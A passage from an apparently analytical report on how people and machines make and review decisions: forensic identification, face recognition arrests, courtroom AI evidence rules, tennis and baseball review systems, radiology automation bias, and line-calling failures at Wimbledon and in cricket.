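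Examiners also differ in how much similarity they require. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute part of their disagreement to these individual decision thresholds, and conclude that three categories don't represent examiners' opinions precisely. Two examiners can see the same features and be equally sure, yet one says "identification" and the other "inconclusive". Adding categories such as "support for the same source" would preserve some of the detail in their opinions.

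### When a face match is only a lead

Face recognition software compares a picture, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Police forces that use it usually have a rule that a match is only an investigative lead. The match informs the detectives' decision, and they are supposed to find other evidence before they arrest anyone.

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had linked a still from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. Detectives then showed six pictures, including his, to a security contractor, who picked him out. The contractor had seen only the video, not the theft itself. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

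The second piece of evidence, like the first, depended on Williams's resemblance to the man in the video, even though on paper the police had followed up their lead. The software had chosen him for that resemblance from a huge number of people, while the other five photographs came from a much less thorough search for similar faces. Anyone comparing the six photographs with the video was likely to choose him, whether or not he was guilty, so the choice had a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

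Even a real eyewitness can confirm the wrong person. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face recognition search pointed to her and the victim picked her from a set of photographs. Prosecutors later dropped the case. A witness who remembers a face imperfectly can also mistake a close lookalike for the culprit. Useful confirmation has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as phone location records or stolen goods.

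Under rules Detroit adopted in 2024 when it settled Williams's lawsuit, police there may no longer arrest someone on a face recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. This rule is better than a general statement that a match is only a lead, because it specifies what doesn't count as corroboration.

Face recognition software can nonetheless improve human judgment if its judgment and the human's are kept separate. In a 2018 experiment, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues gave 20 difficult pairs of photographs to 57 trained facial examiners, and to students and other groups. Each person rated how likely it was that a pair showed the same person. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a pair showing one person would get a higher rating than a pair showing two.

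The typical examiner scored 93%, the typical student 68% and the best algorithm 96%. When the researchers averaged one examiner's ratings with the algorithm's, the typical score was 100%. Adding the algorithm also worked better than adding a second examiner. A typical score of 100% on only 20 pairs is no reason to expect perfect results in practice, but the improvement makes sense if people and software make different mistakes.

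The examiners in that experiment never saw the algorithm's answers. In experiments published in 2023, David Carragher and Peter Hancock tested the more usual arrangement, in which people see a face recognition system's output before deciding, using a simulated system. The advice made people more accurate than they were alone, but still less accurate than the system by itself. They sometimes rejected its correct answers and accepted its wrong ones. In other experiments, telling people that a computer had judged two faces to be the same made them more inclined to agree.

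The 2018 result supports combining two separate opinions with a formula, but it offers little evidence about a detective who looks at a photograph the software has already selected. Algorithms have also improved considerably since then, which makes a person's independent opinion less useful on clear photographs, though not on blurred video. A police force should test its software and examiners on the kind of pictures it actually receives.

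### Three ways to state the result

Forensic scientists can state a result as a category, as a phrase or as a number. A category is the simplest form. The examiner reports that the suspect left the mark, did not leave it, or might have. The jury has nothing to calculate, but it can't tell a barely sufficient match from an overwhelming one. The examiner also has to choose the threshold, although how much certainty a conviction needs is for the court to decide.

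A scientist who reports a likelihood ratio leaves the jury to combine it with the other evidence. This method bases the scientist's whole opinion on probabilities, which cricket's third umpire must not mention.

Verbal scales express the ratio in words. British and American practice has used different scales, so the same ratio can have a different verbal description in each country.

| Likelihood ratio | Typical British or European wording | Typical American wording for DNA |
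|---|---|---|
| 5 | Weak or limited support | Limited support |
| 24 | Moderate support | Limited support |
| 500 | Moderately strong support | Moderate support |
| 50,000 | Very strong support | Strong support |
| 5 million | Extremely strong support | Very strong support |

The number itself can be uncertain. In a US federal case that the legal scholar William Thompson analysed in 2023, two computer programs were used on the same evidence, a very small amount of DNA from more than one person. Both programs calculate how probable the laboratory's data would be if the defendant had contributed to the mixture and if he had not. STRmix calculated that the data were 24 times as probable if he had not. TrueAllele put that ratio between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the comparison population.

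Both results favoured the defendant, but they could lead to different verdicts. Suppose the other evidence made the odds 10 to 1 that he had contributed, a probability of 91%. The first result would lower that probability to 29%, and the second to less than 1 in 100,000.

Thompson traced the difference to the programs' modelling choices, such as how strong a signal must be before the program uses it. A better instrument can show where a tennis ball landed, but it can't determine the correct likelihood ratio for a DNA mixture, because the ratio depends on a model of how such data arise.

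Testers can still check whether a program exaggerates. If its ratios are right, it should favour the wrong claim by a ratio of 24 or more in at most one case in 24. A few hundred samples from known people would be enough to test this. Testing a ratio of 1.2 million the same way would take millions of samples. The larger figure therefore depends much more on the model's assumptions, and a court should know this when it hears the number. A laboratory that owns two programs should also decide which one it will report before running either, so that nobody can pick the more convenient answer.

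Human error also limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose DNA evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a laboratory mix-up would produce a false match. The ratio for the reported match is then only about 1,000, because a mix-up is by far the most likely way for an innocent person to match. Quoting the 1 million without the chance of a mix-up overstates the evidence about a thousandfold.

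Jurors often misunderstand the strength of forensic evidence, whether it is stated in words or numbers. A common mistake is to read a likelihood ratio of 1,000 as odds of 1,000 to 1 that the defendant is guilty, which ignores the prior odds. Kristy Martire and other researchers found in 2013 that people who read that forensic evidence gave "weak or limited support" to the prosecution could become less inclined to think the defendant guilty, when it should have made them slightly more inclined to. This happened less when the strength of the evidence was given as a number.

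Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell found, also in 2013, that mock jurors gave about as much weight to a plain statement that fingerprints matched as to more emphatic versions. They gave the match less weight when the examiner admitted that a mistake was possible. A practical way to present such evidence would be to give the number and the phrase together, then the tested error rate and one worked example of how the evidence changes the odds.

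### Current standards and proposed Rule 707

US Justice Department rules now forbid the department's fingerprint examiners to claim that they are 100% certain, that their method has a zero error rate, or that they have excluded every other person in the world. In the Mayfield case, an examiner had approved a sworn statement describing the match as a "100% identification". The department's examiners still report their conclusions as categories, and many state and local laboratories are free to use other wording. Much of the other American guidance on forensic methods is voluntary.

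England and Wales have had a statutory code of practice for forensic science since October 2023. The Forensic Science Regulator, who issues it, requires laboratories to validate their methods and guard against bias, and a court may take a failure to comply into account. English courts have presumed that computers work properly unless someone produces evidence that they don't. The regulator's guidance favours likelihood ratios for opinions about the strength of evidence.

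In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires the side that calls an expert to show that the expert's methods are probably reliable. It doesn't clearly cover a machine's result presented without an expert. For example, a police officer who only pressed a button could testify about a face recognition match. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, has been trying to close this gap with a new Rule 707.

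*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the first version, which applied the tests in Rule 702 to all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple scientific instruments. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings.

Most commenters thought that "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

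The committee's revised draft covers only artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would also get notice before trial.

The draft note advises judges to reject a system's result in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. An expert could overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and showing that it has a low error rate. This exception is sensible because fingerprint examiners can't fully explain how they recognise a match either, and large tests like Hicklin's are the best reason to believe them. The note also advises judges to consider whether the tests resembled the case at hand, which matters a lot when a system tested on passport photographs has to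 identify a face in a dark street.

Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to seek another round of comments yet and to hear from technology experts in the autumn instead. The law firm Proskauer reports that the committee above it also took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

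The rule would not have helped Mayfield or Williams, even if courts had adopted it. Judges don't apply the ordinary evidence rules when they issue arrest warrants, and neither man's case reached a trial. If a case like Williams's did, the rule would apply only if the prosecutor offered the software's result as evidence. The prosecutor could instead call the witness who picked the defendant's photograph and never mention the software.

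Requiring prosecutors to disclose the search would do more to protect people in that position. The defence would need to know how many people were in the database, where the defendant appeared on the candidate list, and who else was on it. It would also need any notes the examiner made about the original mark or picture before the search.

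## How people act once their calls can be reviewed

Officials who know that a machine may publicly reverse them can start to make different calls, and a doctor who sees the machine's answer first may read a scan differently. Accuracy figures from before a review system is introduced may therefore not hold once it is in use, though the calculations so far have treated an official's accuracy as fixed.

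### Tennis officials under Hawk-Eye

Almog and colleagues used Hawk-Eye records to measure officials' error rates before players could challenge calls, and what changed once they could. The November 2026 revision of their paper compares 109 men's singles matches without challenges with 589 that allowed them. The matches came from 35 tournaments between 2005 and 2008.

The Hawk-Eye records don't include the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred them from where the balls landed and who won the point. If a ball landed out and the player who hit it still won the point, the officials must have called it in. If every shot landed in and the last player to hit the ball lost, they must have called it out. When a review had changed a call, the researchers took the original call from separate challenge records.

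When their calls could be reviewed, officials called more of the closest balls "in". Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Both estimates are imprecise, as the 95% confidence interval for the rise only just includes zero and the interval for the fall runs from a drop of 11.4 points to an increase of 4.0.

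The evidence for an overall shift is better, because mistaken "out" calls also fell by 7.7 points among balls 20 to 40 mm inside the line. The change just outside the line differed by 14.5 points from the average change in the two bands inside it, which would be unlikely if review had made no difference (p = 0.034). Among only the tournaments that appeared both with and without review, the difference shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

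Almog and colleagues think that officials were avoiding mistaken "out" calls because these are harder to put right. An "out" call stops the rally, and players may dispute the chair umpire's decision to award or replay the point. The correction rates fit this explanation. Within 100 mm of the line, reviews corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls, so officials who just wanted fewer reversals would have had a reason to call more balls out.

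Learning could also explain the shift. Under review, officials called 49% of the closest balls in, up from 43%. About half of those balls probably were in, so officials who had learned from the stadium screen that they called "out" too often would have reached a similar rate.

Officials also seemed to react to individual reversals, because their later close calls in the same match tended to avoid the mistake the machine had just corrected. Some of this may be an artefact of counting the reversed call among the calls made before the reversal. A match had fewer than five balls within 20 mm of a line, so that one call can make the earlier calls look different from the later ones even if nobody adjusted. Comparing reversed calls with calls that survived a challenge removes much of this problem. Officials shifted 11.5 points more towards "in" after a reversed "out" call than after one that survived,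 and 6.7 points more towards "out" after a reversed "in" call, though the second estimate is less certain.

Review is unlikely to have caused a large overall loss of accuracy, despite the common worry that officials will concentrate less if a machine can correct them. Within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review (95% confidence interval roughly −2.7 to +0.5). The exception was serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, where the error rate rose by 7.3 points from about 32%. The researchers could measure accuracy but not effort, so officials may have concentrated just as hard on these serves and done worse because they were leaning towards calling them "in".

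All these figures were calculated as if Hawk-Eye's readings were always correct. If its errors have a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, about 9% of readings within 20 mm of the line put the ball on the wrong side. These misreadings make the officials look less accurate than they were, but the effect should be about the same in both periods, so it probably doesn't explain the shift.

### How a change in mistakes affects the value of review

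A tournament deciding whether to buy a review system might count officials' current mistakes and estimate how many the system would correct. That estimate assumes that officials will keep making the same mistakes. The table uses Almog and colleagues' unadjusted figures to show what happens when officials' mistakes change.

| Wrong calls left standing, per 100 balls within 100 mm | No review | Review, if officials had not changed | Review, with the calls officials actually made |
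|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" | 5.6 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Mistaken "out" | 8.3 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 10.2 | 9.0 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and corrections have no drawbacks, review was worth about 32% more than in the simple calculation, because it removed 4.9 mistakes instead of 3.7. But the change in how officials made calls led to about 0.39 more mistaken "in" calls and 1.57 fewer mistaken "out" calls. Since 1.57 is about four times 0.39, the simple calculation overstates the value of review if a mistaken "in" is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out".

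Review still reduces mistakes of both kinds, but it may not be worth the price. Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court per week in 2007, and the researchers assume 625 close calls in that time. Suppose a mistaken "out" costs the tournament $400 and a mistaken "in" costs $4,000. The system then pays for itself under the simple calculation, but not under the one that uses officials' actual calls.

Correcting a call can also do harm. If replaying a point did as much harm as the original mistake, corrections would achieve nothing, and the only benefit of review would be that officials made about 1.4 fewer initial mistakes per 100 close calls.

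### Where umpires draw the line, and how sharply

Baseball's challenge system allows a similar comparison on a much larger scale. Lee and colleagues analysed 4,114,256 pitches that umpires had called balls or strikes, from 2015 to August 24, 2026. Players challenged 8,447 calls in the 2026 part of that period, and the system overturned 53.6% of them.

The researchers measured the location and sharpness of the boundary between called balls and strikes at each edge of the strike zone. The location is the point where an umpire is equally likely to call a ball or a strike, and the sharpness is how quickly the chance of a strike call changes around that point. An umpire who calls a strike on every pitch up to an inch outside the zone, and on none beyond that, has a sharp boundary in the wrong place. Another umpire's boundary may be in the right place on average but so blurred that identical pitches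 often get different calls.

In 2026, umpires' boundaries moved inwards at the bottom and both sides of the zone compared with a forecast from the previous 11 seasons, while the top stayed within its expected range. Sharpness continued along its existing trend. Umpires therefore called fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone without getting noticeably better at telling close pitches apart.

Umpires called strikes on 25.0% of four-seam fastballs just outside the zone, down from an average of 41.9% from 2015 to 2025. They called balls on about 15% of those just inside it in both periods. For changeups, which are slower, the rate of mistaken strikes fell by half, but the rate of mistaken balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

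The new strike zone and the challenges took effect for all umpires at the same time. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the new definition, but they can't tell whether umpires moved their boundaries because they feared being overturned or because they were learning a new zone. Introducing the zone a year before the challenges would have helped separate the two explanations.

The effect of a single overturn was short-lived. After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's boundary moved outwards at that edge of the zone for the rest of the game, compared with games in which the system had upheld a similar call. After a strike became a ball, the boundary seemed to move inwards, but not by a statistically significant amount. The other edges showed no clear change. By the start of the umpire's next game, neither effect was detectable, although a small one could have remained. Umpires seem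 to treat an overturn as a reason to be careful about that edge for the rest of the game, but not in later games.

Umpires may also respond to which team can still challenge. Almog and colleagues cite *Avoiding Being Caught*, a 2026 working paper by Constantine Michopoulos and others, as showing that uneven pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds during a game. Pressure is uneven when, for instance, only the fielding team has challenges left. Only a wrong "ball" can then be reversed, so an umpire who wants to avoid public correction has a reason to call more strikes. A team without challenges could therefore suffer more mistakes as well as being unable to correct them.

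### When to spend a challenge

Each baseball team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system upholds the umpire's call. Let *q* be the chance of an overturn, *G* the gain from correcting the call, and *L* the value of the challenge the team would lose. A challenge is worthwhile when *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, or

*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

In *Challenge or Pass?*, Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026) measured *G* and *L* in runs, the points teams score in baseball. In one first inning, Starling Marte took a called third strike with two runners on base and two outs, which ended the inning. Tracking data put the pitch outside the zone, but Marte didn't challenge. An overturn would have gained 0.782 runs on average, and a failed challenge would have lost 0.090, so Marte needed to be only 10.3% sure the call was wrong. Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged the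 first pitch of a turn at bat with nobody on base. That gained only 0.032 runs, so Lowe should have been 72.6% sure before challenging.

Baseball Savant, MLB's statistics site, publishes a simpler formula in its *ABS Metrics Documentation*, with *L* always set at 0.2 runs. The table compares the two formulas.

| First-inning call | Gain in runs | Confidence needed, researchers' model | Confidence needed, MLB's formula |
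|---|---|---|---|
| Marte's third strike | 0.782 | 10% | 20% |
| A typical call, two challenges left | 0.10 | 47% | 67% |
| The same call, one challenge left | 0.10 | 61% | 67% |
| Lowe's first pitch | 0.032 | 73% | 86% |

Putting one fixed value on a challenge is easy to remember, but it makes players too cautious late in the game, when there are few pitches left to use a saved challenge on. Players seem to understand this. Up to mid-June, teams with both challenges left won 60% of their challenges in the first inning and 36% in the ninth, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*. A team loses little by making a doubtful challenge when the game is nearly over, so the lower rate doesn't mean that players judged pitches worse.

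Pipping-Gamón and colleagues' two samples cover 2,425 games over the season, in which players made 10,558 challenges, about 4.4 per game. The researchers built a challenge policy from the first half of the season and tested it on the 983 games after the mid-season break. Under the policy, players would have made 6.1 challenges per game instead of 4.6 and won 44% of them instead of 55%. But the two teams together would have recovered 0.536 runs per game instead of 0.452. A coach who judged players by their success rate would therefore discourage some worthwhile challenges.

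That gain depends on the researchers' estimate of how well players see pitches. The calculation also keeps each game's recorded sequence of pitches, although a corrected call would have changed what came next. The policy also uses the exact run value of each situation, which a batter has to estimate within a couple of seconds. Still, a team could get some of the benefit by telling players to challenge freely in a few high-value situations, such as a third strike with runners on base.

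### What the quota leaves uncorrected

The quota keeps nearly all calls from being reviewed. In the 983 later games, players challenged about 3% of the roughly 146 calls per game that they could in principle have contested. Reviewing all 146 would have added more than half an hour per game, at the 13.8 seconds that a challenge took in spring training. More than half of the calls that players challenged were wrong, so players are fairly good at choosing which calls to challenge.

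But the filter also leaves many wrong calls uncorrected. Correcting all of them would have been worth 1.347 runs per game, and teams recovered only about a third of that. Lee and colleagues found that when a call was wrong by one to three inches and the team had a challenge left, batters contested only about 19% to 30% of the time, and the fielding side 31% to 65%. Players' decisions followed what they could observe at the time much more closely than the pitch's exact location. They were only slightly more careful with their last challenge, although according to the model they should have set a clearly higher standard for using it.

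After the mid-season break, batters recovered 26% of the run value available to them through challenges, while the fielding side recovered 42%. The fielding side's challenges come mostly from the catcher, who watches the ball arrive from behind the plate. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimate that the errors in batters' challenge decisions have a standard deviation of 2.9 inches, compared with 1.8 for the fielding side. Catchers also vary in skill. According to Baseball Savant, the average catcher recovered 40% of the available run value over the season, and the best, Jonah Heim, recovered 53%.

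Blum reports that the Cincinnati Reds gained 16.8 runs from challenges over the season, while Cleveland lost 13.4. A system meant to correct umpires' mistakes therefore also rewards teams that are good at noticing them. This may be welcome in a sport, where it adds another skill to compete on. It would be harder to defend in a benefits office, where the people least able to spot a mistake or appeal it may be the ones who most need it corrected.

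Tennis players rarely run out of challenges, yet most mistaken calls within 100 mm of the line still went uncorrected. Giving players more challenges therefore wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Players can't challenge mistakes they don't notice, so a designer who wants those mistakes corrected has to let the machine start some reviews.

Teams may still be learning when to challenge. Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reports that teams challenged more often in the playoffs than during the season, and that batters succeeded more often. Both changes would make sense if batters had been too cautious before. The importance of a playoff game is not a reason to challenge more, because it raises the value of later calls as much as that of the current one.

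### Seeing the machine's answer before deciding

Umpires make their calls before they see the machine's reading, but radiologists often see the software's output while they are still studying a scan. They can trust it too much or too little.

In an experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had made 12 of these grades wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggested grade was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82% and 46% of the time.

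These drops are alarming, but the experiment compared good advice with bad advice, not with reading alone. If the least experienced group would have graded 60% correctly without help, good suggestions added 20 points and bad ones took away 40. The software was also wrong on about a quarter of the scans, which would make it a very poor product, and a wrong grade doesn't always lead to a wrong decision about recalling the woman. But radiologists have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right, so in practice they might be less likely to catch its rare mistakes.

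Detection software may make the most skilled readers less accurate. In 2013 Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed a British experiment in which 50 people read 180 mammograms with and without older detection software. The software slightly improved 44 readers' detection of the easier cancers. But the six best readers detected about 14.5 percentage points fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it, perhaps because they were reassured when the software marked nothing. The finding needs a fresh test because the group was very small and the researchers identified it by analysing results they already had.

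In an experiment first published in 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave 180 radiologists chest X-rays and varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the system's predictions did not, even though the system was more accurate than most of them.

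The radiologists made two mistakes in combining the evidence. They gave the machine's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image. When a radiologist and the machine agree, these mistakes partly cancel, because the first makes the radiologist too unsure and the second too sure. When they disagree, both mistakes favour the radiologist's view. When two sources overlap, as the earlier example of shared errors showed, a disagreement is a stronger reason to follow the more accurate one.

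Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the machine alone or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with the machine's advice. This may be too strong for ordinary practice. The radiologists had little time to learn how reliable the system was, their answers affected no patients, and those answers were judged against the readings of a panel of other radiologists. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists worked with AI for much longer and found more cancers with it, although the software also set how many people read each scan.

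The two kinds of mistake need different remedies. Radiologists who record an opinion before seeing the software's are less likely to adopt a wrong suggestion without thinking. But this doesn't help them give a good suggestion enough weight, and it may make them more attached to their own view. A formula that combines the radiologist's opinion with the software's, as in the photograph and face-matching experiments, avoids both problems when the radiologist has no information that the formula leaves out.

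### Whether people lose the skill

Working with a machine may also affect how people perform without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. Endoscopists use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but still did some examinations without it.

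The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Loss of skill is only one of the other possible explanations. The patients may have differed, since nobody randomly assigned them to the two periods. Endoscopists also did about 74% more examinations in the second period (1,382, including 734 with AI), and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Loss of unaided skill would explain that only if the AI made up for just part of the loss, so something else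 about the patients or the work may have changed.

Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the highlights were missing. The distinction matters because a lapse of attention might disappear after a few days without the machine, while specialists who had lost the skill would need retraining. To find out, a hospital could randomly assign some endoscopists to work without AI for several weeks, then compare their results with those of colleagues who had used it throughout.

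### What to measure before and after

The most useful preparation is to run the machine silently for a while before anyone can see or use its results. Almog and colleagues could compare errors before and after review only because Hawk-Eye's records began before review did. The silent period should include many close cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of four percentage points in an error rate near 40%, an organisation needs roughly 2,300 relevant cases before the change and as many after it. Almog and colleagues had only about 280 balls just inside the line from before review, so they can't be sure that mistaken "out" calls there fell.

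The organisation should save every first call before the machine's result appears, even those nobody challenges. It can then count each kind of mistake separately and check whether people have moved their threshold or become better at telling close cases apart. If only the threshold has moved, managers need to decide whether they want the new balance of mistakes. Extra training would be a better response if people are struggling to tell the cases apart.

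Challenged calls are a poor sample of all calls, because players picked them out as likely mistakes. A random sample of unchallenged calls would show which mistakes went uncorrected and which players they hurt. If one group of players loses many more correctable calls than another, the organisation could help that group use challenges, or let the machine start a review when a call is badly wrong.

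When people see the machine's output before making their own call, an overall agreement rate is of little use because it counts accepting the machine's mistakes along with accepting its correct readings. Recording how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice is more useful. Mixing in some old cases with known answers would provide enough machine mistakes to measure the rejection rate. Occasional sessions without the machine would show whether people can still do the work alone.

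If possible, some sites should start later than others, so that a change in patients or workload isn't mistaken for an effect of the machine. The measurements should also continue well after the first few months. The tennis officials' shift towards calling balls "in" appeared larger in the later part of the review period, so anyone who had checked only the first few events might have concluded that review had hardly changed their calls.

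## Planning for a machine that fails

A trial period shows how a machine and the people around it normally behave, but it may not include a time when someone switches the machine off or a bug corrupts its records.

A margin can deal with ordinary measurement error because those errors are mostly small. If a tennis tracker's errors have a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, an error of 10 cm is about 22 standard deviations, which ordinary measurement error should never produce. But the tracker can miss a ball that lands 10 cm out if its cameras are off, a person blocks their view, an operator picks the wrong setting or the software has a defect. A margin wide enough to cover such faults would exclude almost all the close calls that people want the machine to decide.

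Faults also tend to last until somebody notices them. A random error on one ball doesn't make an error on the next more likely, but a camera that is inaccurate for one ball will probably be inaccurate for the next.

### When silence looks like an answer

On July 6, 2025, in Wimbledon's first year without line judges, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was playing Sonay Kartal when Kartal hit a backhand long and the system made no call. Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing. The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted the match, made a phone call, announced that the system had been unable to track the point, and ordered a replay. According to the BBC's *'Human error'*, the organisers later found that someone had mistakenly turned off the tracking on part of the server's side of the court for one game. The system missed three calls in that game, including the one on Kartal's backhand. Helwerth, who didn't know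 the tracking was off, had made the other two himself.

Under the rules, if the system fails to make a call, the chair umpire makes it, and the players replay the point only if the umpire can't tell whether the ball was in. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her afterwards that he had seen the ball out. If so, the rules required him to call it out, although the All England Club said he had followed the established process.

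The replay disadvantaged Pavlyuchenkova, because an "out" call would have given her the game. If she normally won 60% of points on her serve, replaying the point from 40–30 or advantage would have left her about an 88% chance of winning the game. She lost the game but won the match.

The system announced only balls that were out, so Helwerth could not tell whether silence meant that the ball was in or that nothing was tracking it. Assume that the ball was equally likely to be in or out beforehand, and that the tracking fails to detect one in 10,000 balls that land out. If an umpire mistakes a good ball for a clearly long one once in 100,000 good balls, then when the machine is silent and the umpire is confident that the ball was long, it is ten times as likely to have been out as in. If the umpire makes that mistake once in 1,000 good balls, it is ten times as likely to have been in. A light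 showing that the tracking was off would have made this calculation unnecessary, because Helwerth would have known to ignore the silence.

The two earlier misses were also a warning, because random failures as rare as one in 10,000 would almost never occur three times in a game. A tournament could require officials to check the system as soon as an umpire has to make a call in its place, before the next point begins.

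The All England Club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking, according to Sky Sports' *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off in malfunction* (2025). This prevents the same mistake but doesn't alert umpires when tracking stops for another reason. For 2026 the club added "out" and "fault" signs to the scoreboards (Associated Press, 2026). The signs help people who can't hear the calls, but a blank sign, like silence, could mean either that the ball was in or that the system has failed. In June 2026 a line-calling fault stopped play on every court in the qualifying tournament, the second disruption that week, according to a Reuters report carried in Arriyadiyah's *عطل تقني يوقف تصفيات ويمبلدون* (2026). Stopping was inconvenient, but it meant nobody had to play on without knowing whether the system worked.

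Wrong input can cause a false call as well as a missed one. Two days after the Kartal match, the system called "fault" on a Taylor Fritz forehand during a rally with Karen Khachanov. Warner, in *Hawk-Eye complaints at Wimbledon?*, attributes this to the movement of a ball boy or girl. He thinks the fuss was overdone, since there had been two such incidents in ten days of play on 18 courts. The low rate is a good reason to keep the machine, but it also means the umpire gets very little practice at taking over.

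Football had a similar problem with a missing signal in June 2020, when Sheffield United played at Aston Villa. Villa's goalkeeper caught a free kick and carried the ball over his own goal line. Goal-line technology is supposed to make the referee's watch vibrate when the whole ball crosses the line, but the watch did not vibrate, and the referee gave no goal. Hawk-Eye, which supplied the system, apologised and said that the goalkeeper, a defender and the post had blocked all seven cameras to a degree it had not seen in more than 9,000 matches.

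Television replays showed the ball well over the line. The video assistant referee was allowed to check for a goal but didn't intervene. The referees' organisation explained that the officials on the field had received no signal and that the situation was unique. A backup that is used only after the main system sends a signal can't correct the main system's failure to send one.

The match finished 0–0 and the result stood. Villa avoided relegation that season by one point. If Sheffield United had won 1–0 and every other result had stayed the same, Villa would have gone down on goal difference and Bournemouth would have stayed up.

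### Cricket's written provisions

Cricket has more detailed rules for failed technology than most sports. An older edition of the ICC's *Decision Review System (DRS) and Third Umpire Protocol* requires the third umpire to tell the on-field umpire when all or part of the technology is unavailable or has failed. The third umpire still passes on anything useful from the remaining pictures and sound. The review goes ahead as usual, so the original decision stands if that evidence is inconclusive.

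The current ECB protocol for English matches keeps this procedure. It also provides for a white light, a signal that Helwerth lacked. Where the ground has one, the light stays on while the third umpire is temporarily unable to respond, so the on-field umpires know that they have to decide run-outs and similar appeals themselves.

Without line judges, tennis has no human call to fall back on when the machine fails. The chair umpire has to make the call from beside the net, with a worse view of the baseline than a line judge sitting in line with it.

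The match referee can restore a team's lost review if a failure of the technology prevented a proper review, but not if the other equipment could still have produced the correct decision. A team also cannot recover a review if the equipment worked as intended but the evidence was inconclusive. Somebody therefore has to find out quickly whether the equipment failed, which may not be obvious from the result.

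The Ashes Test between Australia and England at Adelaide in December 2025 showed how hard it can be to recognise a failure during play. England thought that Alex Carey, who had scored 72, had edged a catch. The umpire said not out, and England asked for a review. The sound detector showed a spike, but it came several frames before the ball reached the bat, so the third umpire saw no reason to change the decision. After play, Carey said he thought he had hit it. The supplier, BBG Sports, concluded that its operator must have selected the wrong stump microphone, and accepted responsibility.

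The match referee gave England their review back. Carey had added another 34 runs by then, and the rules provided no way to remove them. Australia won by 82 runs. The detector stayed in use, and there were more arguments about it the next day.

This was harder to handle than a blank screen because the third umpire had a result that looked usable. The mismatch between sound and picture could have meant that the timing was off, or that the noise came from something other than the bat. A technician could have checked the timing against a sound with a visible cause, such as the ball hitting the wicketkeeper's gloves. The ECB sends independent technicians to every match with player reviews, partly to protect the integrity of the process, and they would be well placed to make this check.

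The ICC text also lets the match referee, after consulting the teams' governing bodies and others, remove unreliable technology before or during a match. This power is sensible, but changing the equipment mid-match may give the two teams reviews of different quality. Removing the technology would be justified if a fault made its results worse than the umpires' own calls, but probably not if technicians could fix the fault before the next review.

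### The Post Office prosecutions

In sport, the people affected usually know at once that something has gone wrong. The sub-postmasters who ran Post Office branches in Britain often couldn't tell whether the computer had made a mistake or they had.

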